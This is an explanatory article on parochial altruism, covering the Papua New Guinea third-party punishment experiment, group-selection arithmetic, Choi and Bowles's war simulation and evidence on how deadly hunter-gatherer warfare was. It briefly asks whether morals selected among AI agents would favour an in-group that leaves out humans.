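# Parochial altruism: why moral emotions favour the in-group, and whether morals selected among AI systems would exclude humans

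## What is parochial altruism, and why is it hard to explain?

Parochial altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for members of one's own group, combined with hostility toward people outside it. Economists named the combination in the 2000s. Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have since argued over how common it is, whether the altruism and the hostility belong together, and how it could have evolved. Much of the argument goes back to a field experiment that the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea and published in 2006.

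### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

The players came from two neighbouring groups, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. The economist Samuel Bowles points out in *Conflict: Altruism's midwife* (2008) that the groups had no recent history of violence, so a bias between them could not simply be a response to a recent attack.

Each game had three players. The giver received 10 kina, which *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog account of the study, equates with a good day's wages. The receiver started with nothing and took home whatever the giver handed over. The punisher held 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them on punishing the giver, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. Players knew which group the other two belonged to but not who they were. The punisher decided in advance how to respond to every possible transfer, from 0 to 10 kina, so the economists could see how each person's punishment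 changed with the amount given. Many players had little schooling. Bernhard explained the rules to each of them in Pidgin, using coins and cups, and only those who answered her test questions correctly played.

The economists then varied which of the three players shared a group.

| Who shared a group | How hard punishers hit a stingy giver |
|---|---|
| All three players | Hard |
| Receiver and punisher (giver an outsider) | Hardest |
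| Giver and receiver (punisher an outsider) | Much less |
| Giver and punisher (receiver an outsider) | Much less |

In all four arrangements, punishers spent more as the giver handed over less, but they spent far more to avenge a member of their own group than to avenge an outsider. When the victim was an insider, they were also more lenient with a stingy giver from their own group than with a stingy outsider.

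Givers handed over more to receivers from their own group. They were also less likely to split the money equally when the punisher came from their group, and they said beforehand, correctly, that they expected such a punisher to be lenient. Some of the giving was therefore a response to the threat of punishment. From these stated expectations, Bernhard and her colleagues estimated that givers would have handed over about 57% of the average transfer without that threat when the receiver was from their own group, and about 20% when the receiver was not.

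Plain dislike of outsiders does not explain these results well. Punishers who wanted to hurt the other group could have done so cheaply whenever an outsider was stingy, whoever the victim was. Yet they mostly kept their money when one outsider shortchanged another, and punished outsiders most heavily only when the victim was an insider. *Beware of the Others?* explains this as deterrence, since a group known to defend its members protects each of them from attack. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* suggests a more personal motive, in which a bystander who sees an outsider wrong an insider infers "I could be next". Both accounts predict heavy punishment of outsiders who harm insiders, and neither requires a wish to harm outsiders as such.

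According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, most standard games of this type have shown the same pattern, with the harshest punishment when an outsider wrongs an insider. The exceptions tend to come from other designs, such as group games in which the punishers are also contributors, where insiders sometimes punish their own wrongdoers more severely.

### Altruism, parochialism, love and hate

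The word "altruism" has two meanings in this literature, and the game is relevant to each in a different way. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Biological Altruism* explains that, in biology, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own expected number of offspring and raises that of others. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself while its neighbours escape, so it counts as an altruist whatever its motive. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case because they leave no offspring at all.

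In economics, an altruistic preference is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff so that someone else gets more. Someone who gives a stranger 5 kina, even though they expect no punishment for keeping it, shows this preference. Nobody measured whether the kina affected how many children people had, so the step from this preference to evolutionary altruism is an inference. The reasoning is that people who regularly give up resources because of this preference should, over enough generations, also have fewer offspring.

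Punishment is a harder case. Researchers call it altruistic because it leaves the punisher worse off, while the benefit goes to whoever next meets the offender, who now behaves better. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* disputes this. People known to be committed to punishing may deter others from wronging them, but anonymous games remove that benefit by design. Punishment that looks selfless in the experiment may therefore have benefited the punisher outside it.

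Some definitions of parochialism are stronger than others. Bowles's essay uses a mild one, favouring insiders over outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles use the term to mean hostility toward people outside one's own ethnic, racial or other group, and the parochial individuals in their model also give up the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups. A player who gives 4 kina to an insider and 2 to an outsider is parochial only in the mild sense. The mild definition is the safer default because it leaves open whether the person feels any hostility.

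That open question is why psychologists separate "in-group love", the wish to benefit insiders, from "out-group hate", the wish to harm outsiders. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, describe the theory as claiming that evolution joined the two. The claim needs evidence, because either wish can exist alone. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, returned to the Western Highlands and found strong favouritism without any sign of hate. They paired Ngenika and Perepka players in a game where nobody could pay to hurt anyone. One player could pass on part of a sum of money, the other could then pass money back, and the experimenters doubled both transfers. The odds of a larger opening transfer were about six times as high with an insider as with an outsider. Players who moved second tended to raise the level of cooperation with insiders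 and lower it with outsiders. Indifference to outsiders explains the gap just as well as hatred does, and Efferson and colleagues note that a player can be selfish toward an outsider without wanting to harm him.

Researchers also disagree about whether harming an outsider can itself be altruistic. Choi and Bowles apply the term to hostile acts that benefit the actor's own group, and note that a punisher in Papua New Guinea who spent 1 kina to take 3 from an outsider improved his group's relative position. Others object that an act that leaves both the actor and the target worse off is spite, even if it improves the group's relative position. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, agree with the objectors and reserve "parochial altruism" for the combination of altruism toward insiders and spite toward outsiders. A theory of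 that combination has to explain both parts, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

### Why selection should remove both traits

A trait that makes its bearer leave fewer offspring than the neighbours do should grow rarer in each generation. Altruism has this effect by definition, and parochialism usually has it too. Bowles observes that hostility narrows a person's choice of trading partners, political allies and sources of help in bad times, and anyone who acts on it in a fight may die.

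Within-group selection spreads traits that help individuals do better than other members of their group, while between-group selection spreads traits that help whole groups do better than other groups. One can favour a trait that the other selects against.

Suppose one group of ten has eight altruists and another group of ten has two, so altruists make up half of the twenty people. Everyone starts with 2 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 offspring to produce a benefit worth 5 offspring, which all ten members of the group split equally. An altruist therefore gives up 1 offspring and gets back only 0.5 from his own contribution.

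- In the first group, each member receives 4 from the eight altruists. Altruists end with 5 offspring and the others with 6. Altruists' share of the group falls from 80% to about 77%.
- In the second group, each member receives 1. Altruists end with 2 offspring and the others with 3. Altruists' share falls from 20% to about 14%.

The altruists' share falls within each group. But the first group has 52 offspring and the second has 28, and altruists are the parents of 44 of the 80, so their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 55%.

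The result depends on how different the groups are. If each group had five altruists, neither would outgrow the other, and the altruists' overall share would drop to about 44%. Geneticists measure such differences with a quantity called F_ST, the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups. It is 0 when the groups are alike and 1 when each is uniform and different from the rest. Write b for the total benefit an altruist produces and c for its cost. In the example, altruists gain overall only when

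b × F_ST > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, F_ST must exceed 0.2, and in the two groups it is 0.36. Real groups exchange members, which makes them more alike. In the simulated populations of Efferson and colleagues, only about 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups. At that level, the benefit in the example would have to exceed about 14 to 25 times the cost.

A favourable start does not last by itself. If the two groups carried on side by side, the share of altruists would keep falling within each, and the gain to the whole population would eventually run out. The biologist Richard Dawkins called this problem "subversion from within", because a single selfish mutant in a group of altruists benefits from their help, gives none and leaves more descendants. For altruism to last, something has to keep renewing the differences between groups, such as successful groups replacing failing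 ones.

Such doubts led most biologists to abandon group selection in the 1960s, after work by George Williams and John Maynard Smith. William Hamilton's theory of kin selection replaced it. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for altruism spreads when b × r > c, where r measures how likely giver and receiver are to share the gene by descent from a common ancestor. This resembles the condition above because, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes, newer versions of group selection are mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases. Both work only if the benefits of altruism fall disproportionately on other altruists.

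Kinship does not explain the Papua New Guinea results, though. In that game, the recipient gained exactly what the giver gave up, and Choi and Bowles observe that selection would not favour such giving even between identical twins. Accounts based on the extinction of uncooperative groups also have difficulty explaining the results. In these accounts groups are rivals, so people have no reason to extend norms of sharing to outsiders, yet some givers shared with outsiders and some punishers paid to defend them.

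### Darwin's tribes

The idea that competition between groups could favour self-sacrifice is older than any of these models. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined two tribes in the same country, equal except that one had more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members". These members would warn, aid and defend one another, and their tribe would conquer the other. Darwin recognised that a man ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". He answered that the tribe's victory could outweigh the individual's loss, and that this too was natural selection.

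Darwin's argument works like the two-group example, with one group replacing another by conquest. It does not explain hostility toward outsiders, which Bowles notes is missing from Darwin's list of the moral qualities that would spread this way. The omission matters because the arithmetic that shows how altruism can spread does not show how parochialism could spread on its own. Altruists benefit their group in peace as well as in war, but a group of hostile people who will not fight for one another loses trade and alliances and gains nothing in return. Choi and Bowles propose that the two traits could have spread only together, through war.

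### Moral emotions with a boundary

Darwin described his tribesmen as feeling sympathy, fidelity and uneasiness when separated from comrades, not as calculating. People give up payoffs for others largely because of feelings like these, which psychologists call moral emotions. Four matter most here. Empathy is sharing or responding to another person's feelings, such as distress at their distress. Guilt is the discomfort of having wronged someone. Anger at wrongdoing moves people to punish, sometimes on behalf of a stranger. Loyalty is attachment to a group or its members that persists even when leaving would bring greater benefits.

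A moral emotion is bounded by a group when its strength depends on whether the people concerned are insiders. Anger may depend on who suffered, on who did the harm, or on both, and in Papua New Guinea the victim's group made the largest difference. Guilt may depend on whom one has shortchanged, which would fit the higher voluntary giving to insiders, although the economists recorded coins and expectations, not feelings. A bounded emotion can still extend to outsiders. Players gave outsiders something and spent a little on their behalf, so whatever moved them was weaker toward outsiders but not absent.

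The same question arises for AI agents, which are AI models that act on their own over many steps, using tools or dealing with one another. If evolved morality weakens or stops at the edge of the group, which group would morals selected among AI agents favour, and would it include people?

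## How could altruism and hostility have evolved together?

The best-known answer comes from a computer simulation by Choi and Bowles, which followed small foraging groups over thousands of generations as they traded or fought. Members inherited altruism and parochialism separately. War broke out only when enough people were hostile and one side was strong enough to expect to win, whereas earlier models of selection between groups assumed that groups fight. The two traits could last together for a very long time, but neither lasted on its own.

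### Four types of people

Each simulated person carries two genes. One makes them an altruist or a nonaltruist, and the other makes them parochial or tolerant, so there are four types of people. Altruists give up some of their own payoff to benefit their whole group. Parochial people are hostile to other groups and gain nothing from peaceful dealings with them.

Only parochial altruists fight. Tolerant altruists would make sacrifices for their group but are not hostile to its neighbours, and parochial nonaltruists are hostile but will not risk death for anyone else's benefit.

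In Choi and Bowles's model, children inherit each gene from either parent with equal probability, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant nonaltruist are equally likely to have a child of any of the four types. People also choose partners at random within their group. Both assumptions make it harder for the model to support their hypothesis, because they give the genes for altruism and parochialism no built-in tendency to be inherited together.

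They chose the standard settings to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago.

| Setting | Standard value |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | 20 |
| Adults per group (n) | 26 |
| Cost of an altruist's contribution (c) | 0.01 |
| Total benefit of that contribution to the group (b) | 0.02 |
| Gain to a tolerant person from each tolerant member of a friendly group (g) | 0.001 |
| Migration per generation | 25% |
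| Mutation per child | 0.5% |
| Fighters who die in a war, on both sides | 14% |
| Multiplier for further deaths among the losers | 2.5 |

A group of 26 adults has about 78 members when children and old people are included, which is roughly three foraging bands. The migration rate comes from observed movements of hunter-gatherers.

### One generation of the model

Each generation starts with meetings between pairs of groups. The chance that a meeting turns hostile is

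1 − (share of tolerant people in one group × share of tolerant people in the other).

Peace requires tolerance in both groups. If 90% of each group's members are tolerant, 19% of meetings between the groups are hostile. If one group has no tolerant members, every meeting is hostile, however tolerant the other group is.

A hostile meeting between two groups leads to war with probability Δ, the gap between their shares of parochial altruists. Groups with equal shares therefore never fight, however hostile they are. Choi and Bowles justify this rule by noting that human groups, like those of other primates, tend to avoid costly fights against an equal opponent.

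*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) gives the program's rules for the outcome of a war. The group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½Δ, where Δ is the gap in fighters between the two groups. Otherwise the war is a draw, so the weaker group can survive but never win. In either case, each fighter on both sides has a 14% chance of dying. If one side wins, every remaining member of the losing group, including its surviving fighters, then dies with probability 2.5 × Δ, so a gap of 0.4 or more wipes out the losing group.

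Victory spreads the winners' genes because children of randomly chosen members of the winning group replace the dead on both sides, with some moving to the losers' site. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, a mathematical analysis of a similar process, also found stronger selection for fighting when the victors can repopulate a defeated group's land. Choi and Bowles tried a version in which the winners kill fewer people and their surviving fighters have children with the remaining losers. This version favoured parochial altruists even more because the fighters themselves became the parents.

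After the wars, the members of each group play a public-goods game, in which altruists give up some of their own payoff to produce a benefit that everyone in the group shares. Tolerant people also receive their gains from any peaceful meeting with another group. In the table, A is the share of altruists in a person's own group and T is the share of tolerant people in the other group. The last column shows the payoffs when both shares are one half.

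| Type | Payoff after a peaceful meeting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | bA − c | 0 |
| Tolerant altruist | bA − c + gnT | 0.013 |
| Parochial nonaltruist | bA | 0.010 |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | bA + gnT | 0.023 |

Nobody receives the gnT benefit after a hostile meeting. After a peaceful one, tolerant nonaltruists do best whatever the shares of each type, because they contribute nothing and receive both benefits.

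An altruist gets back only b/n from their own contribution, about 0.0008, so giving lowers their payoff by c − b/n, or about 0.009. An altruist's payoff in the table is negative whenever the meeting was hostile and fewer than half the group contribute. Nobody can have a negative number of children, so these payoffs must be added to a baseline that everyone receives. If the baseline is 1, giving reduces an altruist's expected offspring by about 1%.

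People then have children in proportion to their payoffs, but each group always produces 26 adults. Altruism therefore can't spread as it did in the earlier two-group example, where the group with more altruists had more children. A generous group is better off but no larger, and everyone in it gets the same benefit bA, so altruists become a smaller share of their group in every peaceful generation. They can gain only when their group takes over another group's site.

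Finally, a small share of the children mutate to a random type, the parents die, and a quarter of each group moves to other groups at random. If two groups differ by eight parochial altruists, this migration reduces the difference to about six, which makes war less likely. The simulation runs for 50,000 generations and starts with only tolerant nonaltruists, so the first altruists and the first parochial people have to come from mutation.

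### A war between unequal groups

Suppose two groups of 26 adults have 18 and 10 parochial altruists, and everyone else is a tolerant nonaltruist. Tolerant people make up 31% of the stronger group and 62% of the weaker one, so a meeting between the groups has an 81% chance of being hostile. The gap in fighters is 8 out of 26, or 31%, which is also the chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war. The two groups therefore go to war in about one meeting in four.

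If the groups go to war, the stronger one wins 65% of the time and the rest of the wars are draws. On average, 2.5 of the stronger group's 18 fighters die, as do 1.4 of the weaker group's 10. If the stronger group wins, about 77% of the remaining losers also die, which leaves about six of the weaker group's 26 people. The winners' children take the other twenty places.

Before the war, 28 of the 52 people in the two groups carry the gene for altruism. After a victory, about 32 or 33 do, so their share rises from 54% to 63%. The share of parochial people rises by the same amount. The share who carry both genes rises less, from 54% to 58%, because some children of mixed couples inherit only one of the two. A draw lowers the altruists' share, because only fighters die.

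A single victory like this one adds as many altruists as nearly forty generations of peacetime giving would remove. With a basic payoff of 1, giving in the public-goods game would remove about 0.12 altruists per generation from the two groups together.

Fighting still leaves the fighter worse off. A 14% chance of death is about fifteen times the loss from giving in peacetime. The fighter gains something in return, because each additional fighter makes victory more likely and victory gives the survivors more children. But once war has come, a member of the stronger group who becomes its eighteenth fighter ends up about 9% worse off than if he had stayed out of the fighting, counting both his survival and the children he can expect to have at the losers' site.

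In this very unequal war, the sacrifice is much smaller in the weaker group. If one of its nonfighters became the eleventh fighter, the chance of dying in the war would fall from 50% to 43% for each of the other nonfighters. His own would rise only from 50% to 51%, because the protection he gives the group also covers him. The sacrifice is larger when the groups are closer in strength. With 17 fighters against 14, a fifteenth fighter on the weaker side would raise his own chance of death from 16% to 23%.

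Choi and Bowles found that in most states of the population, though not all, a person who switched to being a parochial altruist would lose more than the cost of giving, c, even after counting the direct benefits of fighting. They therefore call the fighters altruists in the evolutionary sense, rather than people who could expect to gain from fighting.

### Two lasting states

Choi and Bowles started the simulation from 100 different mixtures of altruists and parochial people, ran it ten times from each for 5,000 generations, and recorded where the population tended to move next. They found two stable mixtures. In one, about 15% of people are altruists and about 15% are parochial. In the other, both shares are about 85%. A third mixture, between these two, is unstable, and a small change in either direction sends the population toward one of the stable ones.

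| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | About 15% | About 85% |
| Parochial people | About 15% | About 85% |
| Parochial altruists | 4% | Two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | Three-quarters |

If every group were 85% parochial, the rule for hostility would make 98% of meetings hostile, so the average of three-quarters probably includes periods when the groups were more mixed.

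The peaceful population is not the kinder one in every respect. Its members get along with their neighbours and do little for one another.

In the warlike state, nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, so the groups are about equally strong and their hostile meetings usually end without a fight. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population, because that is when groups differ most. In the warlike state, about 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. That is about 19 of the simulation's 520 adults, slightly fewer than die when the stronger group wins the war in the example above. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate of real deaths among early humans that is more than three times as high, and conclude that the model does not need an implausible amount of killing.

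The population can move from one state to the other without any change in the environment. Mutation, migration, the choice of parents and the outcomes of wars all involve chance, which sometimes pushes the population past the unstable point. Selection then moves it the rest of the way. These switches are rare, but they can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Choi and Bowles suggest that such a switch could help explain how quickly people spread from Africa to Australia, since groups with many parochial altruists would have displaced others along the way. The simulation does not test this conjecture.

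### Why the gains go to other fighters

In this model, altruists receive a disproportionate share of the benefits of altruism because of the rule for war. Altruists do not seek each other out, and kinship does not cause the imbalance, because the groups are fairly large, people choose partners at random within them, and a quarter of the members leave each generation.

Equal groups do not fight, so every war is between a group with many parochial altruists and a group with fewer, and only the group with more can win. In the example, parochial altruists make up 54% of the two groups combined but 68% of each fighter's companions in the stronger group. When a fighter helps that group win, most of the people whose children benefit are therefore fighters like him, while most of the people it kills or replaces are not.

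Peaceful meetings similarly benefit tolerant people. Groups with many tolerant members are the most likely to deal peacefully with each other, so the gains from trade go to people surrounded by tolerant neighbours. Hostility and peace each benefit the people who make them common, which is why both states last.

Altruism cannot spread without parochialism in this model, because tolerant altruists do not fight. They lose c every generation, their groups never take over another site, and selection within the group gradually removes them. The result might be different if altruism could spread through peaceful growth or emigration from successful groups, but Choi and Bowles excluded both to isolate the effect of war.

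Parochialism without altruism fails for another reason. With no fighters on either side, there is never a war to win, so hostile people only lose trade. In the peaceful state, that loss averages about 0.016 per generation for a parochial person, which is more than an altruist loses by giving. In the warlike state the loss is almost zero, because so few meetings are peaceful that a tolerant person rarely has anything to gain. Tolerance would be an advantage there only if many people in several groups became tolerant at about the same time.

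### When the result weakens

When Choi and Bowles made groups larger or increased migration in their simulations, the share of parochial altruists and the number of deaths in war both fell. Both changes make groups more alike, because chance has less influence on the makeup of a larger group and migration mixes groups directly. When groups differ less, they fight fewer wars, and the winners' genes differ less from those of the people they replace.

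Deadlier defeats had the opposite effect, because the winners then had more places to fill. As each fighter's risk of death rose from a low level, the share of the population that died in war first increased, but when the risk became very high, few parochial altruists survived and wars became rare. Plausible changes in the cost and benefit of giving made little difference. This fits the model, since the shared benefit never gives a group more children and the cost is small compared with what is at stake in a war.

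The model's link between the two kinds of altruism deserves more suspicion. One gene controls both whether a person contributes to the group in peacetime and whether a parochial person will risk death for it, so any war that spreads fighters also spreads generous people. *Ancestral war and the evolutionary origins of "heroism"*, published in the same year, describes simulations that separate a specific willingness to fight for the group from a general altruism that leads to both fighting and other sacrifices. War selected strongly for the willingness to fight and only weakly for the general altruism. War might therefore explain why people are brave for their group but not why they share food within it.

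### From simulated genes to real people

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, or that genes of this kind could produce behaviour as complex as helping and fighting. They showed only that if people did have an inherited disposition to war, it could have evolved together with altruism. They also note that teaching, chance experiences and other parts of upbringing can redirect or override human parochialism. The model passes traits on only through genes, so drawing conclusions about people today would require adding learning from parents, peers and other adults.

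Many researchers have since adopted such a cultural reading, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible. Böhm and colleagues tested whether the model's basic assumptions and predictions hold as claims about preferences.

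Böhm and colleagues first had to measure altruism and parochialism separately. In earlier studies, people had usually divided money between themselves and someone else, once with an insider and once with an outsider, and researchers had taken the difference as a measure of parochialism. But a completely selfish person keeps everything both times and so appears unbiased. Böhm and colleagues therefore measured altruism by having people divide money between themselves and an insider. To measure parochialism, they had people divide money between an insider and an outsider and keep none of it, so self-interest could not affect the result.

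Altruism and parochialism both mattered for conflict, as the model assumes. In one study, 193 fans of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could spend money to benefit fans of their own club while harming fans of the other. More altruistic people spent more, as did more parochial people, and the two measures together predicted choices better than either did alone. A study of 425 American Democrats and Republicans gave the same result. Together with age and gender, the measures explained 12% of the variation in spending on harming the other side among the football fans, but only about 4% among the Democrats and Republicans.

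However, only 14% of the measurements across all five studies came from people who were generous toward insiders and also favoured them over outsiders, most of them only mildly. Another 43% came from people who were equally generous to insiders and outsiders. In the German and American samples, more altruistic people tended to be less parochial. The model shuffles genes every generation, so the two traits need not occur together in individuals, but it predicts that parochial altruists will be the most common type in a population with a lot of conflict.

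Böhm and colleagues looked for that effect among the Nyangatom, herders in Ethiopia who regularly fight neighbouring groups across the borders with Kenya and South Sudan. They compared 61 people living near the border with 50 who lived several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the border group had been involved in violent conflict, compared with 16% of the others. The border group was more altruistic toward other Nyangatom, as the model predicts, but no more parochial. Almost everyone in both places favoured their own people over the hostile group, so distance from the fighting may have made little difference to how they saw the enemy.

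In a further study, 236 Americans made the same choices for two pairs of groups, one they saw as in strong conflict and one they saw as in little conflict. The possible pairs included men and women, Christians and Muslims, and people who eat meat and people who don't. This time parochialism was slightly higher where people saw more conflict, and altruism toward insiders did not change. Each study found only one of the two changes that the model predicts. Because nobody can randomly assign people to a war, the comparisons also cannot settle whether conflict changes preferences or whether people with certain preferences end up in conflicts.

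The American results are harder to fit to the model for a different reason, because the same person was more parochial toward one group than toward another. In the simulation, hostility is a fixed trait, so a parochial person is hostile to every other group. To match these results, a model would have to allow the same person to be tolerant toward some outsiders and hostile toward others, and explain which groups become enemies.

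## Was warfare among hunter-gatherers deadly enough?

Choi and Bowles simulated wars, so their model could not show whether real ones had killed enough people to matter. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) used evidence from graves and field reports to estimate how much an altruistic trait could reduce its bearers' expected offspring and still spread, given how many foragers died in wars. Bowles estimated that war as deadly as that of the Murngin in northern Australia could sustain a trait that reduced expected offspring by 13%. Among the more peaceful Anbara nearby, the limit was about 3%. Critics have mostly disputed his count of war deaths, but his result depends just as much on how genetically different the warring groups were and on how altruists affect a group's chance of winning, which nobody can measure.

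### The largest cost that war can sustain

Bowles defines war as any event in which a coalition from one group tries to injure one or more members of another. Most such events would have been ambushes and revenge killings, which he likens to boundary clashes between chimpanzees.

In his model, each group has a chance k in every generation of entering a decisive conflict. The losers die out, and the winners take their land, double in number and split into two groups. Groups with more altruists are more likely to win. If the share of altruists in a group rises by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by L times that amount, and its expected size in the next generation rises by 2kL times that amount.

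Bowles then uses an equation that George Price published in 1970, which splits the change in the altruists' share of the whole population into two parts:

change = (variation between groups × effect of altruists on their group's growth) + (variation within groups × effect of altruism on the altruist's own offspring).

The effect on the group's growth is 2kL. The effect on the altruist is −c + 2kL/n, because an altruist loses c but also belongs to the group whose chances they improve. One altruist among n members raises the altruists' share by 1/n, and so gets back 2kL/n. Altruism spreads when the two parts add up to more than zero. Since F_ST is the share of all variation that lies between groups, the largest cost at which that can happen is

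c* = 2 × k × L × [F_ST / (1 − F_ST) + 1/n].

| Term | Meaning | Murngin value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Chance of a decisive conflict per generation | 0.414 | Twice the share of deaths due to war |
| L | Effect of more altruists on the chance of winning | 2 | Assumption |
| F_ST | Share of genetic variation between groups | 0.04 | Genetic samples from seven Aboriginal groups |
| n | People of one generation in a group | 26 | Three foraging bands of typical size |

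In the model, people die in war only when their group loses, and groups lose half of their conflicts on average, so k is twice the share of deaths due to war. Bowles put that share at 20.7% for the Murngin between 1910 and 1930, which gives a decisive conflict every two or three generations. This rate is the number of total defeats that would have the same effect as the steady loss of lives and land, and nobody saw Murngin groups wipe each other out that often.

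For the Murngin, 2 × 0.414 × 2 is 1.656, and the bracketed term is 0.042 + 0.038, or about 0.080. Multiplying the two gives c* = 0.133. War accounted for only 4.5% of Anbara deaths, so the same calculation gives 0.029.

Bowles calculates that without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations, or less than 4,000 years.

Nearly half of each c* comes from the 1/n term, the altruist's own return. A Murngin who gave up less than about 0.064 would get more back, so the trait would not be altruistic. Bowles also gives the limits without this return, 0.069 for the Murngin and 0.015 for the Anbara. These are better measures of how much real sacrifice war could sustain.

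He also worked out the disadvantage of being a warrior who makes no sacrifices in peacetime. In this example, everyone in a defeated group dies, while in a victorious group only the altruists risk death, each with a 20% chance. The warrior's average disadvantage is then 0.2 times the share of deaths due to war, or 0.028 if that share is 14%.

The amount of war cancels out of this example. If wars became half as common, the warrior would run half the risk, but c* would also fall by half. Whether this kind of bravery can spread therefore depends on L and F_ST, not on the death rate. The death rate matters only for altruism that also lowers the altruist's fitness in peacetime, such as sharing food.

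### Who wins, and how different the groups are

Bowles writes that there is no way to estimate L for hunter-gatherers, since it would vary with weapons, terrain and the kind of fighting. With his value of 2, if two groups differ by ten percentage points in their share of altruists, the group with fewer can expect 1.5 times as many deaths in a conflict. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, had used smaller values. He derived L = 1 from a rule under which a group of only altruists always survives a conflict and a group without any always fails. With L = ½, the chances of survival are three-quarters and one-quarter, respectively.

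Since c* is proportional to L, a value of ½ would cut the Murngin limit from 0.133 to 0.033 and the Anbara limit from 0.029 to 0.007. The limits could also be too low, because if the side with more fighters always won, a small advantage between nearly equal groups would matter far more than Bowles assumes.

F_ST can be measured, but the right value depends on which groups fought each other. The geneticist Sewall Wright had guessed that it was about 0.02 for human groups, which would give competition between groups little influence. In 2006 Bowles collected 13 estimates for recent foragers, with a median of 0.076. They ranged from 0.007, between !Kung bands in southern Africa that share a language group, to 0.170 among native Siberian populations.

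Bowles prefers the higher F_ST figures because he thinks prehistoric war was most common where an expanding language group met its neighbours. If foragers mostly fought bands that spoke their own language, the limit would be much lower. With 14% of deaths from war, L = 2 and the altruist's own return left out, an F_ST of 0.076 gives a limit of 0.092, while the !Kung figure gives 0.008.

### Counting the dead

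Bowles examined 34 sources on deaths from war and discarded those he found unreliable or unrepresentative, such as accounts of foragers who mainly fought modern farmers. He kept 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates. War accounted for about 14% of deaths on average in both sets, but the share varied enormously between populations.

| Population | Share of deaths due to war |
|---|---|
| Gobero, Niger | 0% |
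| Anbara, Australia | 4% |
| Tiwi, Australia | 10% |
| Murngin, Australia | 21% |
| British Columbia, 30 sites | 23% |
| Ache, Paraguay | 30% |
| Site 117, Nubia | 46% |

Bowles asked about the Late Pleistocene and early Holocene, which he dated in his 2006 paper to about 150,000 to 10,000 years ago, but ten of the 15 archaeological samples are less than 9,000 years old. Five of those ten come from the Pacific coast of North America.

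Graves can make war look more or less common than it was. Bowles notes that many mobile foragers did not bury their dead, and that archaeologists may be more likely to publish a cemetery with many arrow wounds than one with none. These biases would make war look too common. But many deaths in war leave no mark on the skeleton. United States Army surgeons who treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century found that fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone. Even in modern fatal assaults, only 68% of victims have an injury to the skeleton, according to *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*. Many skeletons are also incomplete. One museum collection from California holds the remains of 2,185 people, but more than 90% of their bones are missing.

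Site 117 (also called Jebel Sahaba), the cemetery with the highest figure, shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. It lies in the Nile Valley and is at least 13,400 years old. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, examined 61 of its skeletons under a microscope and found 106 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Forty-one people had at least one injury, and sixteen had both healed and unhealed ones. Men and women were injured about equally often, and children as young as four had wounds.

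Crevecoeur and colleagues concluded that the dead were victims of repeated raids or ambushes rather than a single battle, which fits Bowles's description of early war. The share who died violently is less certain. Unhealed injuries on the bone were present in 26% of the dead, and the share rises to 54% if people with stone points lying within the body are also counted. Bowles's figure of 46% falls between the two.

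Jebel Sahaba could also have been a special burial place for victims of violence, in which case its figures would not represent the wider population. Crevecoeur and colleagues think this less likely, partly because similar numbers of people at the nearby cemetery of Wadi Halfa had forearm fractures that suggest they were warding off a blow. Even so, only 22% of the people at Wadi Halfa had injuries from violence or accidents, compared with 62% at Jebel Sahaba. Without Jebel Sahaba, the plain average of Bowles's archaeological estimates would fall from 14% to 11%.

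### Murder or war?

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, challenged the claim that foragers were warlike. They took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard sample of the world's cultures and recorded every killing in the main early descriptions of each. They found 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi. In 55% of the cases where killers and victims were clear, one person had killed one other. Ten of the societies had no case with more than one killer. Only a third of the events were disputes between groups, or 15% if the Tiwi are excluded. Most of the others arose from personal motives, such as quarrels over a woman or revenge on a particular killer.

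They also gave reasons to expect little war. Mobile bands are small, have no leaders who can order anyone to fight, and own little worth stealing. Their members have relatives in other bands and can usually move away from a quarrel.

Bowles (2013) replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that Fry and Söderberg had measured how many killings were acts of war, whereas his model needs the share of all deaths that were due to war. A society can have many murders and still lose enough people in war for altruism to spread. For example, the Tiwi were the exceptionally violent case in Fry and Söderberg's sample, yet Bowles estimates that war caused 10% of their deaths, which is below his average.

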